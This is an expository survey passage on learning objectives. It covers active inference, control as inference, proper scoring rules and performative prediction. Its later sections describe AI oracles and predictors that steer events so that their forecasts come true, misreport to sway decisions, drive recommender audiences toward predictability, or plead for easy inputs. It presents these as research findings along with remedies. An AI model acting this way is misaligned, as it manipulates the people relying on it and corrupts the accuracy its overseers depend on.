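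The ordinary policy gradient fits the same successes but weights each question in proportion to its success rate. A question the model solves half the time counts ten times as much as one it solves 5% of the time. With eight attempts per question, MaxRL reduces this ratio to about three, and with more attempts the weights become nearly equal. In a comparison on mathematics, the ordinary policy gradient led to higher accuracy on a single attempt, while MaxRL solved more questions at least once in several attempts.

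Song and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch and tested it on logic puzzles. The best runs that mixed the data sources beat the best that used them in separate stages, including on puzzles larger than any in training. But when they counted all the computation, separate stages gave better accuracy at intermediate budgets. In a model with 760 million parameters, mixing other text into the math training left math accuracy about the same and preserved more of the model's earlier learning, but lowered its coding accuracy. After further training on code, the models trained on mixed data overtook the one trained in stages.

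The staged models also used MaxRL, so these comparisons mainly test when to mix the data. Song and colleagues tested the shared loss more directly by comparing it with a weighted sum of two separately averaged losses on the same data. The shared loss did best in two of three puzzle settings, but the weighted sum often did better in the third. The best weight varied between runs, so the weighted sum would probably need more tuning than the shared loss.

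### Sums, bounds and update rules

A "single" objective can be a sum, a bound or a shared update rule. The two-room agent illustrates the differences. It always sees a wall in room A and a fair coin in room B. In this example, both rooms offer the same task reward.

If the agent's objective is reward minus λ times prediction error, its choice of room gets credit for the error when the error is part of the reward, but not when it is an auxiliary loss. The sum alone doesn't specify which is the case. Lv and colleagues' objective doesn't have this ambiguity, because the model's answers can't change demonstrations that already exist.

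The bound changes what training rewards. The policy gains by visiting states where the model is accurate, and the model gains by predicting high returns. Once the model has learned that the coin is fair, the agent has no reason to prefer either room. But if the model's early estimate of the coin is wrong, the agent gains by staying in A and may never see enough flips to correct it.

When prediction and control share an update rule, the credit an action receives depends on how developers select the data. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms, A and B, and predicts what it will see, and its developers keep only the attempts where the prediction was correct. The agent is always right in A and right half the time in B. If it first chooses the rooms equally often, two thirds of the kept attempts come from A. Fitting the policy to these attempts with cross-entropy raises the probability of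 choosing A from 0.5 to 0.67, and further rounds raise it to 0.8 and then 0.89. Each round uses an ordinary likelihood loss on fixed data, but the selection rewards the agent for choosing the more predictable room.

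## Active inference: goals written as expectations

The objectives in the previous section all used a reward or another measure of success. Active inference, the theory of behaviour that grew out of the free-energy principle, is an attempt to do without one. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) contrasts this approach with reinforcement learning because it represents goals as a probability distribution rather than a score. If the attempt succeeds, wanting something is a way of predicting it, and a system built only to predict could have goals.

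### Free energy

An agent can rarely observe everything that matters to it. It receives an observation o, such as a thermometer reading, and has to infer a hidden state s, such as whether the room is warm. Its model contains P(s), the probability it gave each state beforehand, and P(o | s), the probability of each observation in each state. After the observation it holds a belief, Q(s). The variational free energy of that belief is

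F = KL(Q(s) ‖ P(s)) − average over Q of log P(o | s)

Champion, Bowman and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between complexity and accuracy in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*. Complexity, the first term, is how far the belief has moved from the prior. Accuracy, the average in the second term, is high when the states the agent believes in make the observation probable.

Suppose the agent expects the room to be warm with probability 0.8, and its thermometer is right 90% of the time. The thermometer reads "cold". If the agent keeps its belief at 0.8, F is 1.86. Bayes' rule gives a belief of 0.31, which lowers F to 1.35. No belief can lower F further, because 1.35 is the surprise of the reading itself, −log 0.26, where 0.26 is the probability of "cold" under the model. To lower F further, the agent needs a different reading. If it turns on the heating and the thermometer then reads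 "warm", the surprise is 0.30.

The agent can revise its belief, which is perception, or change the reading, which is action. Here both reduce the same number. Its expectation of warmth helps it interpret the thermometer and also works like the setting on a thermostat.

### Expected free energy

An agent that plans ahead has to compare observations it hasn't made yet. It uses its model to forecast the states and observations that would follow each sequence of actions, here called a plan, and scores the plan by its expected free energy:

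G = risk + ambiguity

Risk is KL(forecast ‖ preferences), the divergence between the observations the agent forecasts and those it prefers. Ambiguity is the average entropy of P(o | s) over the forecast states. A thermometer that is right 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.33, and one that is right 60% of the time has an entropy of 0.67, so the agent prefers to use the first if nothing else differs. In the simplest versions, the agent chooses each plan with probability proportional to e^(−G).

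*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) proves that the same quantity has a second form:

G = −(average log-preference) − (information gain)

The log-preference of an observation is the logarithm of its probability under the agent's preferences. Information gain is how much the agent expects the observations to change its beliefs about the states. An agent that minimises G therefore looks for both preferred and informative observations, without a separate curiosity bonus.

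### Reward as a log-probability

A related approach, control as inference, starts from reward and turns it into a probability. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a yes-or-no variable to the model at each step for whether that step was optimal. The probability of "yes" is e^r, where r is the reward. Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a valid probability, so a constant is subtracted from all of them if necessary. The agent then infers which actions it probably took, given that every step was optimal.

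If each action has only one possible result, each course of action gets a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The resulting policy maximises average reward plus the entropy of its action choices. Dividing the rewards by a small number, called the temperature, makes the entropy matter less. As the temperature approaches zero, the policy approaches one that maximises reward alone.

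This result fails when outcomes are random. Suppose a safe action has a reward of −3, while a risky one has a 10% chance of 0 and a 90% chance of −10. The risky action averages −9, but its probability of being optimal is 0.1 × e⁰ + 0.9 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.10, compared with e⁻³, or about 0.05, for the safe action. The inference therefore favours the risky action two to one. It also gives the lucky outcome a probability of more than 99.9% if the risky action is taken, because it is conditioned on success.

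Levine says the error comes from assuming that the agent can influence how the gamble turns out as well as whether to take it. He corrects this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and letting only the action probabilities change. The agent then compares average rewards and takes the risky action about once in 400 choices.

Translating between rewards and preferences takes one line each way:

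preference(o) = e^r(o) / (sum of e^r over all observations)

r(o) = log preference(o)

For example, rewards of 1.386 and 0 have exponentials of 4 and 1, which normalise to preferences of 0.8 and 0.2. Taking the logarithms of these preferences gives rewards of −0.223 and −1.609. These also differ by 1.386, so a reward maximiser would behave as before.

Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, show that one version of active inference, which multiplies the preferences directly into the agent's model, is control as inference with log-preference as the reward. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, explain that the more popular version, which minimises G, differs from control as inference in where it puts the goals. Control as inference keeps them in the separate "optimal" variable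 and leaves the model of the world unbiased, whereas active inference puts them into the distribution over observations, which produces its information-gain term. Control as inference has no such term and explores only by varying its actions at random.

### Matching a distribution and maximising a reward

The translation preserves the goal but not what the agent does about it. Take an agent that sees either a green or a red light and has preferences of 0.8 for green and 0.2 for red. The colour is the only state that matters and the agent sees it perfectly, so ambiguity is zero and G equals the risk. For a plan that always produces green, the risk is

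1 × log(1/0.8) = log 1.25 = 0.223

For a fair coin flip between the colours, it is

0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) = 0.223

The two are exactly equal. The table adds two other plans, and the average reward of each plan if the reward is the log-preference.

| Chance of green | Risk | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.223 | −0.223 |
| 90% | 0.037 | −0.362 |
| 80% | 0 | −0.500 |
| 50% | 0.223 | −0.916 |

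A reward maximiser picks certain green, while an agent that minimises risk picks the plan that gives green 80% of the time and is indifferent between certain green and the coin. The risk equals minus the average reward, minus the entropy of the outcome, so for the same average reward, a plan with more varied outcomes has lower risk.

Levine's agent also values variety, but only in its own actions. If one button always gives green and another always gives red, it presses the green one 80% of the time and so matches the preferences too. If it chooses between a button that always gives green and one that flips the coin, it presses the green button twice as often as the other, because its objective doesn't reward the coin's randomness. The active inference agent presses them equally often.

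The size of the rewards therefore matters here. Doubling them all leaves a reward maximiser's choices unchanged, but it raises the translated preference for green from 80% to 94%. With more extreme preferences, the two aims nearly coincide. If the preference for green is 99.9%, certain green has a risk of 0.001 and the coin has a risk of 2.76. A designer who wants maximisation can approximate it by writing the goal as a near-certainty.

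Even the agent's indifference to the coin depends on how its model represents the colour. So far, the colour has been a state that the agent discovers by looking. Suppose instead that the model has only one state, "the coin machine is running", and treats the colour as noise in the observation. Looking then reveals nothing about the state, so the ambiguity is 0.693 and G rises to 0.916. This is the reward maximiser's figure with the sign changed, and the agent now prefers certain green. Gottwald and Braun point out more generally that changing P(o | s) can completely change an agent's ranking of actions, even if each action leads to the same observations as before.

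In the first description, the agent counts every flip as information worth 0.693, no matter how well it knows that the coin is fair. This is similar to the noisy television problem. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) splits information gain into one part about states and another about the model's parameters. For a coin known to be fair, only the part about states is nonzero.

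### One kind of state or two

Some proponents conclude that desires are a kind of prediction. On this view, to want a warm room is to expect one so firmly that you act to warm the room instead of revising the expectation. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* rejects this, arguing that explaining behaviour requires some states that track what is probable and others that track what is valuable, and that the two differ in their direction of fit. Critics also doubt that predictions could motivate anyone without implausible assumptions about how many predictions are wired into the brain and how specific they are.

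The objection also applies to the mathematics, because risk is computed from two distributions, the agent's forecast and its preference. A traveller who wants to catch a train might express this as a preferred probability of 99%. She would catch it 30% of the time on foot and 95% of the time by taxi. The risk is 2.62 for walking and 0.04 for the taxi, so she takes the taxi. If she used her preference as her forecast, she would expect to catch the train 99% of the time either way. Both risks would be zero, so she couldn't tell which option was more likely to get her to the train and would have no reason to pay for the taxi.

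Champion and colleagues distinguish a forecast distribution, which describes what the agent expects, from a target distribution, which describes what it prefers. They prove that if the target distribution uses both P(o | s) and P(s | o) from the agent's model, the states the agent prefers must be exactly those it already expected. For example, an agent that expected a cold room could not prefer a warm one. They find this pair of assumptions only in older presentations of the theory.

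Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, defend the theory against the worry that its mathematics contains no term for desire, and distinguish between its formulations. In the planning version, at least, the preference distribution plainly functions as a desire. Krupnik (2025) defends the theory differently in *Born to act*, arguing that the dichotomy is unnecessary. He defines desire as an inference in several layers, which starts from the agent's emotional dynamics and ends with how much confidence to place in particular courses of action.

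Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum see a dilemma here for predictive processing, the wider family of theories that explain the mind in terms of reducing prediction error. A theory with only one kind of mental state is simple but leaves parts of agency unexplained, while separating beliefs from desires explains more but makes the theory resemble reinforcement learning more closely.

The mathematics of planning supports the second option. The forecast and the target are both probability distributions, but evidence changes only the forecast, which is much of what people mean by the difference between a belief and a desire. Krupnik's proposal might still describe how brains produce desires, but planning needs a target that stays fixed when the forecast changes.

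So the agent has a reason to make the world match its target, which a designer or evolution supplied, but no general reason to make its forecasts come true. The traveller forecasts that she will probably miss the train if she walks, so she acts to prevent that. The ambiguity term is a partial exception, because it favours states in which observations are easy to predict, whether or not the agent prefers them.

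### Where the formula comes from

The usual argument for expected free energy, G, is that an agent that always minimises free energy must expect its future actions to do so too, and since it doesn't know what it will observe, it has to minimise the expected amount. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) accept the premise but argue that the natural extension of free energy into the future uses the belief the agent will hold after each observation, whereas G uses the belief it holds before.

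The difference between the two formulas is the information gain. For the coin in the first description, the natural extension is 0.916, and subtracting the information gain of 0.693 gives the 0.223 in the table. Exploration therefore comes from the definition of G, not from minimising free energy. In one way of writing the natural extension, information gain even appears as a penalty, so an agent would pursue its goals while learning as little as possible. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models (2021)* likewise notes that expected free energy does not have the general form of variational free energy.

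Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement that explicitly uses two models, an accurate one and a copy biased towards the agent's preferences, and minimises the divergence between them. Under their approximations, this divergence equals the risk without the ambiguity. They say their argument is against the claim that the free-energy principle requires G as an objective, not against using it as one.

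Champion and colleagues find that some papers define risk over observations and others over hidden states, which gives different values of G. The definition over states has a derivation, but only two of the four standard formulas for G follow from it. All four can be recovered from the definition over observations, but nobody has rigorously justified that definition.

Preferences over observations and preferences over states can also conflict. Suppose a sensor has two readings and shows the true state 60% of the time, and the agent would like to see the first reading 80% of the time. Even if the world were always in the first state, that reading would appear only 60% of the time. Solving for the matching state preferences gives 2 and −1, which can't be probabilities. Champion and colleagues point out that agents with either kind of preference work well. The problem arises when a designer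 needs both, or wants to translate one into the other.

Friston and colleagues had offered a defence in 2023. They showed that the formulas agree when a system has almost no random fluctuations and observations reveal its state. The ambiguity term is then redundant, but they keep it in applications so that agents seek out unambiguous situations. Champion and colleagues accept this as a link between the two free energies in a well-behaved special case. The defence leaves open what justifies the formula when observations are noisy, which is when ambiguity makes a difference.

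Gottwald and Braun question whether active inference has a single objective. In the popular version, the value of a plan depends on the agent's beliefs, so minimising one total free energy would change the objective every time a belief changed. Most implementations ignore this dependence and minimise one free energy to infer states and another to choose actions. Gottwald and Braun regard this separation as a design choice that does not follow from the mathematics.

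### Agents in practice

Comparisons of active inference with reinforcement learning rarely test whether an agent can do without reward. Torresan and colleagues observe that researchers who put active inference agents into standard reinforcement learning environments commonly treat the reward signal as the observation the agent prefers. The agent still receives the reward but uses it differently from a reinforcement learning agent.

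Torresan and colleagues gave agents preferences over states directly. Four agents navigated a small grid, with goals that were either hard or soft (how strongly the agent preferred the goal), and with or without intermediate goals along the route. The agents with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how their actions changed the environment. Designers of reward functions face the same choice when they add rewards for partial progress. A distribution that replaces the reward still has to be specified well.

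Gottwald and Braun used their own grid worlds to compare several formulations of active inference with control as inference and ordinary utility maximisation. Control as inference and utility maximisation behaved similarly, but the active inference formulations differed widely from one another, depending on how they combined preferences with the model. Some of these formulations approximate successive hidden states as independent, which can prevent goal-directed behaviour even in simple navigation.

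In *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023), Champion, Grześ and colleagues had agents built from deep networks steer a shape to the correct side of an image. Agents that maximised reward learned the task, but an agent that minimised expected free energy failed. It moved the shape down at every step and became very good at predicting the result.

That agent differed from a successful one only in its information-gain term, which was meant to produce curiosity. The term compared two networks, one that forecast the next state and one that inferred it from the next image. A large gap should mean that the agent has learned something. As implemented, however, the agent scored higher when the gap was small, so it did best by repeating an action whose result it could already predict. Surprise minimisation favours predictable actions in much the same way.

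Champion and colleagues later compute information gain from the forecast distribution alone, and state that this prevents an agent from giving up exploration. The failure therefore comes from one approximation of the formula, which the researchers tested in a single simple environment. The failure was also hard to spot from the agent's predictions, because they were excellent for the one action it took.

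## Scoring a predictor whose answers change events

An active inference agent has a target as well as a forecast. An oracle, a system that only answers questions, needs no target because its developers can train it solely on the accuracy of its answers. Some safety researchers therefore consider oracles safer than agents. But people act on an oracle's answers, so scoring it on accuracy can still reward it for changing events.

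### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule scores a forecast based on the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Negative squared error and the log of the probability given to the actual outcome are both strictly proper. Negative absolute error is not proper, because someone who thinks rain has a 70% chance would do best by reporting 100%.

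These definitions assume that the forecaster's report doesn't change the probability of the event. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. If the report can change the probability, a forecaster can also gain by making the event more predictable, as the concert forecaster did.

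*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a better scoring rule could prevent this. The forecaster knows a function f, where f(p) is the true probability after a forecast of p. The paper proves that for every strictly proper rule, there is some f whose only self-consistent forecast is not the best-scoring one. If f is a random smooth function, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 1. The learning term is zero at a self-consistent forecast, so away from the extremes such a forecast can be optimal only if the steering term happens to be zero too.

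In one of their examples, a newspaper forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The squared loss, however, is lowest at a forecast of 100%, which raises the chance of a run to 94.6% and has an expected loss of 0.054. The best of the low forecasts, about 3%, has an expected loss of 0.078. A newspaper paid for accuracy would earn most by causing the run.

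### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues showed that, for squared loss on a yes-or-no event, the error of the best-scoring forecast is at most its distance from 50% times the forecast's influence. Influence is the most that the true probability can change per unit change in the forecast. In the earlier coin example, the influence was 0.2 and the optimal forecast was 66.7%, so the limit is 3.3 percentage points. The true probability was 63.3%, so the actual error equals the limit. In the concert example, the influence was 0.5 and the optimal forecast was 100%, so the limit is 25 points, and the actual error was 20.

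They also simulated 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes. The average error was 0.100, measured as the straight-line distance between the forecast and true probabilities. Wrongly moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another gives an error of about that size. Because the responses were random, the simulation doesn't show how large such errors would be in practice.

With two outcomes, a special scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes. Let G(p) be the expected score of an accurate forecast of p. The forecaster exaggerates until the cost of a further misreport equals the gain from steering, which happens when

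error = influence × G′(p) / G″(p)

For squared loss, this ratio grows with the distance from 50%. If G is e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K everywhere. With K = 50, the concert forecaster would publish 62% and the true probability would be 61%.

However, the same small misreport would lower the score about 4,000 times as much near a probability of two thirds as near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any rule this accurate has stakes that vary exponentially. No one would pay an expert millions for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. A model trained with such a rule might also predict poorly wherever the stakes were low.

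With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and for weak influence the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the influence. A geometric picture suggests why. Forecasts over three outcomes fill a triangle, and G is a bowl-shaped surface above it. The forecaster can misreport along a contour line, where G stays level, if doing so shifts the actual probabilities toward higher G. The error is roughly the influence times the radius of the contour. To keep errors tiny everywhere, every contour would have to be a tiny circle, but the contours of one bowl can't all be tiny and still cover the triangle.

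### Audits, conditions and competition

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) added audits that penalise a forecaster for departing from the probability that held before the forecast. Suppose that probability is 60%, and a forecast moves the true probability a quarter of the way towards the reported value. Under squared loss, the best report is 65%. An expected audit penalty of twice the squared departure from 60% lowers the best report to 61%, but no finite multiple removes the exaggeration entirely.

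Paying a fixed amount minus the audit penalty does work, because the forecast then affects the pay only through the audit. However, the auditor has to be able to recognise a misreport, and Chan sees no clear way to impose such audits on an algorithm. It is also debatable what counts as an honest forecast. In Chan's second model, extreme forecasts push the probability back towards 50%. Publishing an honest forecast of 90% lowers the true probability to 64%, which makes the forecast wrong.

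Another approach is to forecast what will happen under each possible response. Suppose many people will be infected unless officials order social distancing, and officials order it only when a forecast puts the chance of many infections above 50%. Any forecast above 50% is then wrong because distancing prevents the infections, and any forecast below 50% is wrong because the infections occur. But "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the officials decide. Boeken and colleagues show that the correct conditional forecast is fixed if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision.

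The forecaster can still gain by influencing the decision. In an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm, one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%, and the decision-maker takes the one with the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead to the first action and an expected squared loss of 0.25. If the forecaster claims the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected loss falls to 0.19. Nobody discovers the false claim, because nobody tries the first action. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent misreporting for every way forecasts might affect decisions.

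They offer two remedies. The first rewards the forecaster for how well the decision turns out, plus an accuracy bonus too small to justify a worse decision. This requires quantifying what the decision-maker wants. The second penalizes only the forecast's inaccuracy and leaves out the part of the loss that comes from the event's own uncertainty. Two independent outcomes of the same forecast are enough to estimate this penalty, but one-off events provide only one. If two concerts with a published forecast of θ both sell out, the penalty is (1 − θ)². If neither does, it is θ², and if only one does, it is θ² − θ, which is negative and so a small reward. The average penalty is (θ − p)², where p is the true probability, so the accurate forecast of 0.6 now has an average penalty of zero and the forecast of 1 has one of 0.04.

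In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) has two or more predictors compete, and each one's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others. Making an event more predictable raises all their scores, so a predictor gains nothing by steering events that way. Suppose two predictors both claim that the better action succeeds 20% of the time, when the true figure is 50%, and the decision-maker believes the higher forecast for each action. Either predictor can then report 50%, which leads the decision-maker to take that action, and outscore the other by 0.09. Hudson proved that if the predictors know the true probabilities, the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium.

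Hudson also trained networks on a toy problem with eight actions, letting the gradient pass through the decision. Under an ordinary score, the predictor became more accurate about the chosen actions, but its accuracy across all eight improved early on and then declined. The decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

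### What training procedures find

Most of these results concern the best possible report, which training may never find. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when training does lead a learner to steer events. They call an incentive revealed if a learner with ample data and capacity would come to act on it, and hidden if it would not.

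In the first test, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. Doing so adds 0.25 to the current squared error but makes the first number easier to predict then. Models trained only with gradient descent, which treats each target as fixed, almost never did this.

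The researchers then added population-based training (PBT), a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate. PBT trains many copies of a model in parallel and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst 20% with the weights and settings of the best 20%, then slightly changes the settings. A copy whose second prediction happens to drift above 0.5 gets easier targets, so PBT is more likely to keep it. With large populations, the models often learned to make the high prediction, even though the loss function had not changed. The newspaper editors who kept the forecasters with the lowest losses selected for exaggeration in the same way.

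The second test used reinforcement learning. An agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its reward at the next step by 1. An agent trained only on immediate reward should defect, and it did when trained with a plain policy gradient. It often cooperated when trained with population-based training (PBT), especially with large populations and short intervals between PBT steps.

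Cooperation appeared even when PBT judged agents on a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it is already receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation when PBT evaluates it. When they replaced PBT with a policy-gradient outer loop, agents cooperated only if the loop summed rewards over more than one step.

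Correlation could also mislead a learner that had no outer loop. A Q-learning agent that counted only immediate reward ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. Because it usually repeated its last move, cooperation usually earned 0 and defection −0.5, and the agent attributed the previous move's effect to the current one. The researchers had given it a favourable starting state and one bad memory of defecting, without which it always learned to defect.

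### A simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A recommender learns by gradient descent to predict which article a user will click, and uses its predictions to choose the top article. Showing a user an article raises that user type's interest in similar ones. Users also return more often if the top article interests them. A recommender can therefore become more accurate by learning its users' tastes, by changing those tastes, or by losing users whose clicks it predicts badly.

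The researchers compared 20 recommenders trained separately with 20 trained using population-based training (PBT), which selected for accuracy every ten steps. They repeated the comparison 20 times. PBT raised accuracy faster, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained.

A more accurate recommender might change its audience more even if it has no incentive to, so it is fairer to compare recommenders of equal accuracy. PBT produced more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it. The simulation has drift built in, and the results held only when the audience changed faster than individual interests. It therefore shows that selecting for accuracy can speed up such drift, but not how much it does so on real sites.

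Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this with context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that makes its environment easier therefore passes the benefit to a competitor. With swapping, the results of both unit tests came close to those without PBT, although small populations with the shortest interval still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation. It failed in the news feed, where it slowed ordinary learning and did not clearly change the drift under PBT. They think the copies developed different audiences, so what a recommender learned in one no longer suited the next.

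### Scoring only unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the counterfactual oracle, which earns a score only for answers that nobody reads and receives zero for all others. A random event occasionally hides an answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores that answer against the outcome. As long as the oracle can't tamper with the scoring, it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

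In one experiment, a small network was trained to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts that nobody read, but not on those that people did. For example, a company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8 when people read a forecast of 6. The self-consistent forecast was 10.5, because the company would have earned 10.5 if people had read it.

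The design thus gives up accuracy about the world in which people read the answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that this can be an advantage for warnings, which should prevent what they predict. A town may want to know how bad a flood would be if nobody acted on the forecast. But Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone reading the answer knows its premise is false. A founder who asks about her start-up's chances wants to know what will happen after she and her investors have seen the answer.

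An unread answer also needs an outcome to be scored against, so someone has to try a medical treatment, for example, even when the forecast about it is hidden. The users also cannot ask a second oracle the same question while the first answer is hidden, because the first oracle might then predict the effect of the second one's answer. A comment on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* raises the same problem for rival organisations. If several firms forecast the same market and hide their answers at different times, each oracle learns from prices that the others' answers have moved.

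Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that may only choose from a short list of safe answers. The list limits the oracle's influence, but people still read every answer, so the oracle can still be rewarded for self-fulfilling predictions. For example, an oracle rewarded for naming the share that will rise most could make a share rise by naming it.

### Several self-consistent answers

If people will read an answer, it can be accurate only if it is self-consistent, meaning that it still holds after they react to it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training towards stable points by holding the outcome probabilities fixed during each update, so that only the learning term affects the update. Treutlein and Hudson describe the same idea in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. The newspaper used this method when it refitted its concert forecast to past results.

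Developers who train a model this way don't control which stable point it reaches. In the bank example, refitting leads to a forecast of 10% if the initial forecast is below 60%, and to 90% if it is above 60%. Whether the bank suffers a run can therefore depend on the model's initial weights. Squared loss doesn't favor either result, since an accurate forecast has an expected loss of 0.09 in both cases.

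Heitzig is more concerned that a capable oracle could choose between self-consistent answers to serve its own goals. He therefore proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a rule that leaves it no choice. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted any subset of it, including the empty subset, which represents no answer. If several sets qualify, the oracle reports the smallest.

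The smallest interval is easy to find under two conditions. The true probability must rise continuously with the announced one, or at least never fall, and announcing a range must not lead to a true probability outside those that its individual values would produce. The interval then runs from the probability when no answer is given to the stable point that repeated refitting would reach from there. Suppose the concert has a 40% chance of selling out if the newspaper publishes nothing. Refitting gives 50%, then 55%, and so on up to 60%, so the oracle reports "40% to 60%". Any figure that readers pick from this range leads to a true probability within it.

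This loses precision, and the result also depends on which rule the designer picks. In Heitzig's start-up example, 10%, 80% and 90% are all self-consistent, and the chance of success is 40% if the oracle gives no answer. Refitting from 40% leads down to 10%, so the smallest set leaves out 80% and 90%. It also has gaps, because the founder's unease about a wide range breaks the second condition. A variant that must include every self-consistent value gives a range of 10% to 90%, which treats those values equally but gives the founder very little information.

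The method also depends on estimates of how people would react to many possible answers, although only the answer given is followed by an outcome. A network can learn these estimates with an ordinary loss. Heitzig also requires that no gradient pass back to the network through the choice of answer, because training with such a gradient could reward the network for steering events.

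## Whether a trained predictor comes to pursue predictability

If training holds outcomes fixed during each update, it doesn't reward a forecaster for steering them. Some safety researchers worry that a system trained only to predict might still come to choose its outputs for their effects. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* describes a short story about this, *The Parable of the Predict-O-Matic*. In the story, a forecasting system meant to maximise accuracy comes to make self-fulfilling predictions and nudge people towards more predictable behaviour.

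The argument behind the worry has four premises:

1. The system's predictions affect what it later observes.
2. Some of these effects make later observations easier to predict.
3. Training favours whatever lowers the loss, including such effects.
4. The trained system generalises from this and seeks out such effects in new situations.

Some of these premises are better supported than others. Agents that predict the results of their own commands already influence what they observe. In several experiments described earlier, selecting or rewarding systems for accuracy favoured those that made their own observations more predictable. The last premise rests mostly on argument, because a system can have a habit with predictable results without seeking predictability.

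### Predictions that change later inputs

*Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* calls an environment interactive if a system's inputs depend on its earlier outputs or internal states. Ordinary pre-training isn't interactive, because the documents already exist. In the essay's example of an interactive environment, a system names a promising material for solar cells, and its developers then train it on journal articles about that material so that it can answer follow-up questions. The terminal agents trained with ECHO are in a similar position, since they learn to predict the terminal's replies to commands they chose.

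Suppose the system is choosing between pyrite and hematite as its answer, and articles about pyrite are confusing while those about hematite are clear. The essay suggests that the system might look ahead, as a speaker looks ahead to the next word to choose between "a" and "an", and pick the answer whose whole continuation fits together best. It would then name hematite partly because the articles that followed would be easier to predict.

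A commenter objected that this would be inconsistent, since a system that predicts an article about pyrite shouldn't make pyrite less likely because the article is odd. Suppose pyrite has a probability of 0.6 and is followed by one of 1,000 equally likely articles, while hematite has a probability of 0.4 and is followed by one of 10. Each pyrite continuation then has a probability of 0.0006 and each hematite continuation 0.04, so a search for the single most probable continuation picks hematite. But the pyrite continuations add up to 0.6, so a system that samples from its own probabilities names pyrite 60% of the time. The preference for the more predictable subject therefore comes from the search rather than from training. The essay's author accepted the point but expected practical systems to use rough search methods that make such errors.

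A system might also have influence that nobody intended. In the essay's second example, people watch a model's output while it learns. If the model wrote a plea for help that requested an input of zeros, someone might supply them, and a long run of zeros is very easy to predict.

One remedy in the essay is to keep the system from knowing that it is a program that exists in the world. However, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* points out that a predictor can produce self-fulfilling forecasts without that knowledge. It only has to believe in a forecaster whose predictions always seem to come true, and keep revising its account of the future until the account seems plausible. Other remedies in the essay cut the connection between outputs and inputs directly. Developers could choose all the training data in advance, or restore the network's earlier state after an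 answer and before any input that results from it.

### What training gives credit for

Whether training favours the plea for zeros depends on the training procedure. Suppose the text so far discusses a new European law and the actual next word is "about". If the system puts nearly all the probability on the plea instead, the probability of "about" falls from 0.2 to 0.001 and its surprise rises from 1.6 to 6.9 nats, which adds 5.3 to the loss. If someone then supplies 100 zeros in place of ordinary text, the loss might be 2 nats lower on each, or 200 lower in total.

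Gradient descent nevertheless trains the model not to make the plea. The loss compares the first prediction with the actual next word, "about", so the update makes that word more likely and the plea less likely. Training on the zeros teaches the model to expect zeros after a plea, but no derivative passes back from them to the plea. Making the plea would reduce accuracy now and make later inputs easier to predict, and only the first effect enters the gradient for the plea.

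The essay's author replied that systems learn abstract patterns as well as word sequences, so a model might recognise a context in which pleas lead to zeros, which would help it predict the zeros. But training would still need some way to credit the plea for producing the zeros.

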